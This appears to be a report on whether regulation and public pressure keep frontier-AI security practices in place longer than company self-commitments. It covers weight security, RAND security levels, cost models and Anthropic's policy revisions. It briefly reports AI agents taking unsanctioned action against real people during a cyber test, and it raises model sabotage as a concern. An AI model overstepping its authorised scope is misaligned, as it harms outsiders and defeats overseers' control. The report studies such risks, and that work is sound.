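# Do public pressure and regulation make AI security practices last longer than industry self-commitments?

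## AI security practices, and what it means for one to last

An AI security practice is a measure that protects an AI model, its weights or the systems it runs on from theft, tampering, misuse of access or escape from a test environment. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, first adopted most of these measures by choice. In 2023 they began to promise them publicly, often at a government's invitation, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since passed rules that cover some of these measures. A company may therefore maintain a practice because of its own commitment, outside pressure or the law. Comparing how long practices last under each requires defining the practice, identifying what sustains it and deciding what counts as its end.

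### Five kinds of practice

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why thieves want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, while running a stolen copy of such a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also avoid the developer's filters and monitoring.

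*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. The limit helps prevent theft because frontier weights run to terabytes, so a thief would need a long time to extract them and would have to go unnoticed throughout.

Access limits govern who may use a model, and in what form. Anthropic manually vets the users to whom it gives models without its usual output filters, checking whether their organisation is legitimate and how well it protects its information. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress on behalf of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points to two larger programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give trusted defenders access to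 models with strong hacking skills.

Insider defences guard against people who already have access. Anthropic's controls include two-party authorisation, which means no employee can reach the model weights without a second person's approval.

Developers test whether models can break into computers, so they should isolate test environments to keep attacks from reaching outside systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, disclosed that AI agents (models that act through software tools) took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. A simple isolation measure is to give the test machine no route to the internet. Meserole described a related precaution for higher-risk uses, which is that no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

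Outside testing brings in people with no stake in the model passing. Anthropic pays outsiders who report "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

### The RAND security levels

RAND's report also supplied the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level (SL) on the scale corresponds to the class of attacker that a system can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

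| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, external security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, multiparty authorisation, an insider threat programme |
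| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent security layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent security layers |

The scale does not cover insiders until SL3, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to achieve it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation that had top priority.

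The scale covers only theft of weights. It does not cover misuse through ordinary customer access or theft of the research ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a parallel set of five levels for those ideas. RAND also said that its levels were not a compliance regime, so a company "at SL3" has passed no examination. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, but called this a personal estimate of something not publicly stated. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them at roughly SL3 in 2026, and neither estimate is based on an audit.

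### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published frameworks by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All except Naver's included measures to secure model weights.

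Most frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's recommends SL2 once a model gives meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and SL3 once it speeds up AI research to a specified degree. It recommends SL4 for a model that could automate such research, with the proviso that the whole field must do the same. Anthropic's equivalent is ASL-3, the security and deployment safeguards it applies to models that could help produce chemical or biological weapons.

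A promise of this kind is conditional, which makes it harder to record whether the company kept it. The company doesn't have to do anything until a model crosses the threshold, and it usually runs the test for that itself. All twelve frameworks also included provisions for revising them.

### What can hold a practice in place

A self-commitment is a promise a company makes about its own conduct and can change without anyone's permission. Public pressure is the penalties that customers, employees, investors, campaigners or the press impose on a company without using the law. Regulation is a requirement set by a public authority and backed by a legal penalty. Regulatory threat is the prospect of regulation if companies do not act by themselves. It is a separate force because it can change what a company does before any rule exists, and it can fade without any repeal.

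These definitions classify a practice by what happens when a company stops it, regardless of why the company started. This matters for pledges made at a government's request. In July 2023 the Biden administration brought seven companies to Washington (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and announced, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it had "secured" their commitments. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that autumn. Six did so, and the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* stressed that the accompanying list of recommended processes was not mandatory. Governments prompted these pledges, and the prospect of legislation may have helped to sustain them. But the pledges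 count as self-commitments because a signatory that abandoned them would have broken no rule.

The American commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. One is to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, restrict them to staff whose jobs require access and run a programme to detect insider threats. Another is to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The companies "intend" all eight to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the document describes itself as only a first step towards binding obligations. If such regulations arrive, the pledge lapses as planned and nobody has broken a promise. If they don't, it should run indefinitely, though the text appoints nobody to check that the companies keep it. The text also doesn't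 specify whether a single state's law, or a foreign one, would release the signatories.

The July text was narrow in scope. Where it mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it applies even to a company that trails its rivals when that company surpasses its previous best model. Both versions protect only unreleased weights. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien noted that the announcement gave no guidance on when a company should publish weights, and questioned how much force it would have without legislation.

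The pledge that followed in Seoul has a different weak point. In May 2024 sixteen organisations, including Samsung, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, including through robust security controls for unreleased weights. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. However, the text allows their approaches to "evolve in the future" if they give reasons in public. A company could therefore lower its security, explain why, and arguably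 still keep the Seoul promise.

A law can also make a company follow a policy that it wrote itself. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights. Regulation creates the duty to have and follow a framework, but the level of protection in it is still largely a self-commitment because the developer chooses it. A company that ignores its framework breaks the law, but one that rewrites the framework to require less may not.

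*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. A voluntary measure that becomes common practice can therefore become a standard that courts use to judge negligence, which makes dropping it legally risky even though no statute requires it. Until courts have applied that reasoning to AI security, it is safer to class such measures as self-commitments that carry some legal risk.

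### Durability

Durability is how long a practice continues after the conditions that led to its adoption have changed. For example, a company might restrict access to its weights while it is comfortably ahead, then face a rival that catches up three years later, when every delay begins to cost sales. Durability is measured from that point, so what the company does in the following months is much better evidence of it than the three easy years before.

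A company's security practice and its public promise to follow that practice can end at different times, and outsiders mostly see the promise. The company may delete the promise from its framework while its engineers keep the control running, or leave the promise on its website long after the control has lapsed.

Durability is also distinct from strictness (how much a rule demands) and effectiveness (whether it stops the attacker). A password requirement could stay in force for decades and protect very little. attacksurfaceai relays reports that in April 2026 access granted to a contractor let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited launch. If the reports are right, the access limit was in force but ineffective, and it would be a mistake to record the failure as a broken promise.

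A practice can end in five ways. The most obvious is open withdrawal. In Wildeford's example, which comes from outside security, Google decided in 2025 to remove its commitment not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Another is dilution, which means rewriting a promise or rule to weaken it, such as by changing "we will" to "we aim to" or raising a threshold just as a model approaches it. Dilution is harder to date than withdrawal because a framework may go through several revisions, only one of which matters.

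A company may quietly fail to carry out a pledge while leaving its wording unchanged. Four developers agreed at the British summit of 2023 to open their systems to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to do so by late April 2024. The signatory may also close, sell itself or stop building frontier models, leaving nobody to keep its promise. Finally, something better may replace the practice, such as a stronger technical control or a law that requires the same thing. The White House text provided for this last kind of ending, which should not be counted as a failure because the pledge would have succeeded.

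### Measuring it

An invented example shows how a comparison could work. Twenty companies each make one security pledge. In the first year after conditions change, 5 of them weaken it. In the second year 3 of the remaining 15 do the same. The share that survives both years is the product of the two yearly survival rates:

(1 − 5/20) × (1 − 3/15) = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

After two years, 12 of the 20 pledges (60%) are intact. The risk of weakening fell from 25% in the first year to 20% in the second, which might mean that the least committed companies weakened their pledges first. The same calculation works for legal requirements if repeal, dilution and non-enforcement count as weakening, so the two survival rates can be compared.

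Companies that drop out need separate treatment. Suppose 2 of the 15 companies had closed at the start of the second year with their pledges intact. Statisticians would remove them from the count at that point, leaving 3 failures among 13 companies and a survival rate of 0.75 × 10/13, or about 58%. This is fair only if the companies that left were no more likely than the others to weaken their pledges, and they may well have been more likely to if competition drove them out.

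Promises that nobody can check are a larger problem, because an unobserved breach is counted as a survival. If outsiders can verify only 5 of the 12 surviving pledges, the true survival rate could be anywhere between 25% and 60%. The bias also favours vague promises, because an observer could never say when a pledge to maintain "appropriate" security had been broken. ailabwatch, a newsletter critical of the companies, complained that the security recommendations in Google DeepMind's framework lacked the details that would make the plans credible. A survival table would list such a recommendation as intact for as long as the page stayed online.

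A practice's survival also doesn't show that the pledge caused it to last. Suppose the companies would have kept 8 of the 12 surviving practices anyway. Then only 12 of the original 20 pledges were ever in doubt, and 4 of those survived, a rate of 33%. This is a serious possibility in AI security. RAND observed that companies have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and the White House text called for the protection that a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. Measures that require a developer to give up something it values are a better test of whether pledges matter. The SL4 controls are one example, since RAND expected them to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below.

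## The argument that voluntary measures are dropped when they stop paying

Measures that cost a developer speed or convenience, such as RAND's SL4 controls, are the likeliest to lapse if nobody outside the company insists on them. The argument for expecting this draws on the economics of security and of industry self-regulation. It has four premises:

1. A company keeps a voluntary measure while its benefit to the company exceeds its cost.
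2. That benefit changes with competition, technology and public attention.
3. Much of the harm from a breach falls on outsiders, so a measure can stop paying while society still needs it.
4. An outside requirement adds a cost of dropping the measure, and this cost does not depend on how useful the measure is to the company.

If all four hold, a measure required from outside should outlast the same measure adopted voluntarily. This claim is comparative, so a failed law refutes it only if self-commitments lasted longer under the same conditions.

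### When a company keeps a measure

Premises 1 and 4 together give a condition. A company that weighs only money keeps a measure when

private benefit + expected loss from public reaction + (chance of detection × penalty) ≥ cost

The private benefit is the expected loss that the measure prevents. The second term is the damage public pressure would do to the company if it dropped the measure, multiplied by the chance of that pressure. The third is the legal penalty multiplied by the chance that a regulator finds out.

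Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $60 million a year on a security control for its model weights. The weights are worth $2 billion to it, and the control lowers the yearly chance of theft by 4 percentage points. This prevents an expected loss of $80 million a year, so the company keeps the control. Then a rival wins most of the company's customers, and the value of the weights falls to $500 million. The control now prevents an expected loss of only $20 million a year, so the company drops it.

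A 10% chance of a public reaction costing $100 million adds $10 million to the left-hand side, which leaves it $30 million short. The expected penalty under a law has to make up the difference. A $100 million penalty is enough if the regulator detects 30% of violations, but if it detects only 5%, the penalty has to be $600 million.

| Situation | Private benefit | Public reaction | Expected penalty | Total | Choice at a cost of $60M |
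|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights worth $2B | $80M | – | – | $80M | Keep |
| Weights worth $500M | $20M | – | – | $20M | Drop |
| Weights worth $500M, public reaction | $20M | $10M | – | $30M | Drop |
| Weights worth $500M, public reaction and law | $20M | $10M | $30M | $60M | Keep |
| Weights worth $250M, public reaction and law | $10M | $10M | $30M | $50M | Drop |

The last row shows a limit of the fourth premise. The expected penalty stays at $30 million however little the weights are worth, but it only lowers the value at which the company drops the control. That threshold is $1.5 billion with no outside pressure and $500 million with the public reaction and the law together. For the company to keep the control regardless of the weights' value or public opinion, the expected penalty would have to cover the whole $60 million cost, which means a fine of $200 million at 30% detection or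 $1.2 billion at 5%.

The example also illustrates the third premise. Suppose a theft would cost outsiders $1.5 billion, because the thief could use the model without its safeguards to attack hospitals or design a weapon. The company's lost customers don't change that figure. The control still spares outsiders an expected $60 million a year, and the company's own $20 million brings the total benefit to $80 million. Dropping the control saves the company money but leaves society worse off.

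### The Gordon-Loeb model

The condition treats a control as something a company either has or lacks, but companies also choose how much to spend on security. The standard model of that choice comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Krutilla and colleagues (2021), who extended the model to account for changes over time, call it foundational.

The model starts with v, the chance of a successful theft if the company spends nothing on protection, and L, the loss the company would then suffer. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of theft to S(z). Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no sum brings the chance to zero. The company's gain is

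net benefit = [v − S(z)] × L − z

and it is largest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of curves S(z), Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. Other curves can break that limit. They also showed that a company may do better to leave its most vulnerable information underprotected, because protecting it can cost too much. Weights that a leading state wants to steal could easily fall into that category.

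In an invented example, the chance of theft is S(z) = 10% / (1 + 0.08z), where z is security spending in millions of dollars. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the best amount to spend is $37.5 million, which lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 2.5%. If the loss falls to $500 million, the best amount falls by two-thirds to $12.5 million, and the chance of theft doubles to 5%. The company would still be spending on security, and outsiders might not notice the cut because its published policy could stay the same. Under this model, a company is therefore at least as likely to quietly weaken its security as to openly withdraw its commitments.

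In later work for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) describe an extension that adds harm to outsiders, so that L becomes the combined loss to the company and outsiders. If outsiders stand to lose $1.5 billion on top of the company's $500 million, the best spending for society is $37.5 million, three times what the company would choose. This increase also has a ceiling, which for the same families of curves is 37% of the expected outside loss. That loss is $150 million in the example, so the ceiling is about $55 million, well above the actual increase of $25 million. For regulation, this means that even very large outside harm does not justify unlimited spending.

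### When rivals do not match a measure

Competition changes the value of a company's weights, and it can also increase what the company gives up by adopting a safeguard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, argues that careful development takes time and money and can make a company lose the advantages of being first. A developer might accept that loss if its rivals did the same. If they don't, it falls behind and the public still faces the risks they create. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each does better by leaving it to the others.

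Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt a safeguard that costs $60 million. Each safeguard is worth $50 million to both companies, because a serious accident at either would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that adopts the safeguard alone also loses $40 million in sales to its faster rival. One developer's gains and losses are then:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
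|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | +$40M | −$50M |
| Developer does not adopt | +$90M | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $50 million better off without the safeguard. The rival faces the same choice, so neither adopts it and both end with nothing, although each would prefer the $40 million it would get if both adopted it. An expected penalty above $50 million for going without the safeguard would give both a reason to adopt it. If the law applies to only one of them, that company adopts the safeguard, loses sales to the other and has a strong reason to lobby for repeal. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, warns of a similar problem, in which strict American requirements could favour competitors in countries such as China.

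Companies can sometimes avoid the problem without a law. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help: trust between developers, large gains if they all hold back, small losses for a company that holds back when others don't, small gains for those that take advantage of its restraint, and large losses for all if nobody holds back. They also concede that being first may not be worth much in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their argument applies when being first has at least moderate value.

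It is harder for companies to sustain a voluntary scheme by punishing one another. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that competition law rules out many of the penalties they might use, and that a member can avoid the rest by leaving. But he also finds that enough companies may stay to keep a scheme going, especially if they expect its collapse to bring costly regulation.

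Voluntary safety commitments can work in theory if breaking them is punished. In the game-theory model of *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), punishing all risk-taking during a short AI race could leave society worse off. Results were good in every scenario when developers could choose whether to make a binding pledge and either their peers or an institution punished those who broke it. This narrows the fourth premise, because a company could write its own promise as long as someone else could penalise it for breaking it.

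AI developers' pledges mostly lack that second part. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six systems of AI governance and gave these pledges the lowest mark for resilience, partly because rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety. The ratings carry limited weight because they are one analyst's judgement. But developers make the same argument about rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic cites a collective action problem as a reason for rewriting its safety framework.

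### Evidence for the premises

Companies seem to judge security much like other spending. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed saw its main benefit as avoiding the cost of breaches, and their firms spent between 3% and 12% of their IT budgets on it. However, a survey for the same project found that all firms had trouble estimating their future losses from breaches. An AI developer is probably in a worse position, because frontier weights have no market price and nobody knows how often states try to steal them. The first premise is therefore about what managers believe a measure is worth, which they can overestimate or underestimate for years.

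Attention changes those beliefs. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and found that such firms raised their security spending immediately and significantly. The breaches often hurt that year's earnings but usually had no significant long-term financial effect. The second premise requires companies to spend more when security gets attention and to cut back once the attention has passed. The four cases support only the first of these.

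The benefit of a measure can also grow. A developer whose models earn more each year has more to lose from theft, so by the same argument it would add controls. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, that the largest AI companies weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. This fits the argument that companies drop voluntary measures that no longer benefit them, but the finding concerns safety commitments in general, and the companies may have improved the protection of their model weights over the same period.

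The third premise has the best support. The executives in Gordon and colleagues' interviews gave "little, if any, consideration" to losses that a breach would cause other people. Lam and Seifert (2023), in *Regulating Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*, similarly conclude from theory that firms tend to invest too little in security. Customers can't easily correct this because, as Askell and colleagues argue, they can't judge the safety of a complex model any more than passengers can judge aviation software. Even well-informed customers would have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. In the case of American chemical plants, Mitch and colleagues report that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site. An attack could harm these neighbours far more than the plant's owner.

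On the fourth premise, Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, from nuclear power to payment cards. All seven tried to change companies' incentives, some by penalising neglect and others by making contracts or other privileges conditional on compliance. The researchers could not establish which approach produced the best security because too little information about companies' performance was public. Their study is good evidence of how regulators try to change incentives, but much weaker evidence of how well they succeed.

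A penalty may also improve security less than it appears to. Gordon and colleagues showed that if a company's security budget is fixed and already well divided, a rule that moves money towards one measure lowers the company's overall security. In the model of compulsory reporting in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although enforcement can shift the balance. An outside requirement prolongs the measure it names, but the company may cut something else to fund it.

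If courts instead held the company in the first example liable for $750 million to the victims of a theft, the control's 4-point reduction in risk would save it an expected $30 million a year, the same amount as the fine. The company would also be free to replace the control with a better one. But victims would have to trace their losses to the stolen model, which might be impossible. Lam and Seifert compared liability with minimum standards, disclosure rules and consumer education, and concluded that regulators need to coordinate them.

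### Objections

Developers may not need a law to make them protect their weights, which are their most valuable property. Mitch and colleagues set out this objection and add that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to protect them. The objection is persuasive for ordinary thieves and the cheaper controls. But a company acting in its own interest considers only its own loss, which in the Gordon-Loeb example justified only a third of the spending that society needed. Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives are enough against the most capable states, and they cite former employees of AI companies who described lax security and a fear of slowing progress. Companies also have less self-interest in practices other than weight protection, because access limits turn away paying customers and isolating a test environment mostly protects other people's computers.

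A second objection is that companies don't reconsider every control from scratch. Suppose $45 million of the $60 million yearly cost in the first example was for building the control and $15 million was for running it. Once the company has built it, only the running cost matters, so a benefit of $20 million is enough to keep it without any law. The staff who operate a control will also defend its budget, and removing it takes work. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, dropped its commitment to the most demanding safeguards regardless of what rivals do, but still commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections.

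That commitment is itself voluntary, so it is weak evidence that the protections will last. Inertia also gives the company no reason to build the next upgrade, which it has yet to pay for, and a move to new data centres can lead it to reconsider an old control. Some controls remain a burden after they are built. Two-party authorisation, for example, slows researchers every time they need access, and the temptation to relax it grows with the pressure to release a model. The objection probably holds for automated controls that nobody notices, but not for those that interrupt people's work.

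Some managers would protect outsiders even at a loss. In the first example, after the weights lose value, managers willing to give up $30 million a year for safety would have the same effect as the law. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven only by profit in order to study a worst case, but they do not believe this and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Lenox is more pessimistic and expects shareholders to remove altruistic managers or competitors to drive their companies out of business, except perhaps where a few owners control a company and accept lower returns.

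His mechanism could take years to work on a very profitable company that was giving up only $30 million. It would work faster if acting on conviction meant delaying a major model while rivals released theirs. Governance can protect conviction to some extent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but the board approves changes to the safety policy and only has to consult the Trust. A company can also lose its conviction when the people who hold it leave, so a change of leadership is a better test of whether it lasts than the founders' years in charge.

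Laws can also fail to deter, because a penalty matters only while the law is in force and someone enforces it. If the company sees an even chance that the rule will lapse before anyone catches a violation, the expected cost of a $100 million penalty with a 30% chance of detection falls from $30 million to $15 million. The penalty then has to double to have the same effect. The legal authority for the American chemical-site rules, for example, expired in 2023. Most laws are still harder to drop than a company's policy, because repeal needs a public decision by a legislature, while a company can change its policy whenever its leaders agree. An expiry date removes this advantage, since the rule then ends unless legislators act to save it.

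Finally, there is no benefit in keeping a measure that is no longer needed. If another developer published an equally capable model for anyone to download, stealing the weights in the example would add little to the danger, and a law that still required the control would waste $60 million a year. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews of American projects have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed the clean energy that environmentalists want. He argues that companies should first try a practice voluntarily, so that legislators have evidence that it works before they require it, and self-commitments would be useful for this even if they did not last.

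Legislators can reduce the waste by requiring a result, such as resistance to a given class of attacker, and letting a regulator update the details. But companies will lobby for weaker terms at every update, and the regulator needs enough technical knowledge to judge whether a measure has stopped being useful to society or only to the company.

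## What AI developers have done with their own commitments since 2023

If companies drop voluntary measures that no longer benefit them, the record since 2023 should show AI developers loosening the commitments that slow them down the most and cost the most money. Most of that record is what the companies publish about themselves, so it contains much more evidence about their promises than about their controls.

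### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the text, and gave a company a point for every indicator that its own publications showed it had met. They did not count leaks, press reports, outside analysis or anything published after December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

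The average score in Wang and colleagues' published abstract is 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. Its three indicators were cybersecurity for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and no company earned all three. One version of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this report uses 17% because five companies with at most two points each could earn no more than 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

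A zero means that a company published too little to earn the point. The company may lack the control, or it may have the control but not disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about weight security could undermine it. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose as much without making their weights easier to steal.

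Bug bounty scores are a better indication of what companies do, because a company has to publicise a bounty to attract reports. The average score on that commitment was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. It is unlikely that those eight all had programmes they didn't disclose, and some probably had no bug bounty for their AI systems.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect what they would have done without a pledge. The study also measured companies at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether a company was doing more or less at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. Answering that requires following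 a single policy through its revisions.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has issued at least eight revisions since. The original version called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the stricter safeguards were ready.

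The promise had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. From that point all its safeguards depended, at least in principle, on what rivals did, although this condition was in a footnote.

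The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists other changes made in the October 2024 revision. The revision removed a commitment to protect models at the lower ASL-2 standard against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic reasoned that no model at that standard was yet dangerous enough to need this protection. The revision also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 controls with a description of the result they should achieve. This lets engineers swap a control for a better one but gives outsiders less to check.

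The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of capability tests from three months to six. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It said teams had tested often instead of well because the interval was short. The delay was small, and Anthropic reported it when nobody outside the company was in a position to find it, though a critic could still object that the company extended a deadline it had just missed.

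Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model. It amended a footnote on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

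Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the standard did not require protection against either group. Its main concern at this level was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards to get help with chemical or biological weapons, and a jailbreak that works for everyone is more likely to lead to that than theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The standard also covered models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and for those Anthropic feared sabotage by the model more than theft.

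The argument is reasonable for the threat it describes, but a frontier model's weights are worth stealing for other reasons too. RAND's scale includes defence against insiders from SL3 up, so the amended standard is weaker than SL3 on this point. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Its security measures that month still included two-party authorisation for access to weights, and its earlier plans had included an insider threat programme and decoys such as fake model weights. The company had narrowed the list of attackers it promised to withstand just before the promise came into force, but nothing published shows that it removed a control.

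### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the policy's central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer contains that language.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
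|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release | No general pledge; delay in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections | Company's own commitment | Company's own commitment |
| Security at about SL4 | Company's own commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that speed up AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks | One threshold, close to the old upper one, and no such case required |
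| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that its own is safe. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay a model. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

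The company's main reason was the collective action problem. It conceded that a developer with weak protections had not yet overtaken a careful one that paused, but thought this likely enough to prepare for. In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties that had built up since 2023. First, thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Second, the political climate favoured competitiveness over regulation. Third, the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach without government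 help.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that it had a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause.

This is close to what the argument's first premise predicts. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built, which it said it had managed "at reasonable costs", and withdrew its commitment to those that would have been most expensive before it had to pay for them. However, the tests were ambiguous, which also made the old promise harder to keep honestly, and a company unconcerned about costs might have changed that part too.

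The timing of the change to the AI research threshold is suggestive. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two old thresholds, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold. But the company had published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement, so it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

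### What critics and defenders made of it

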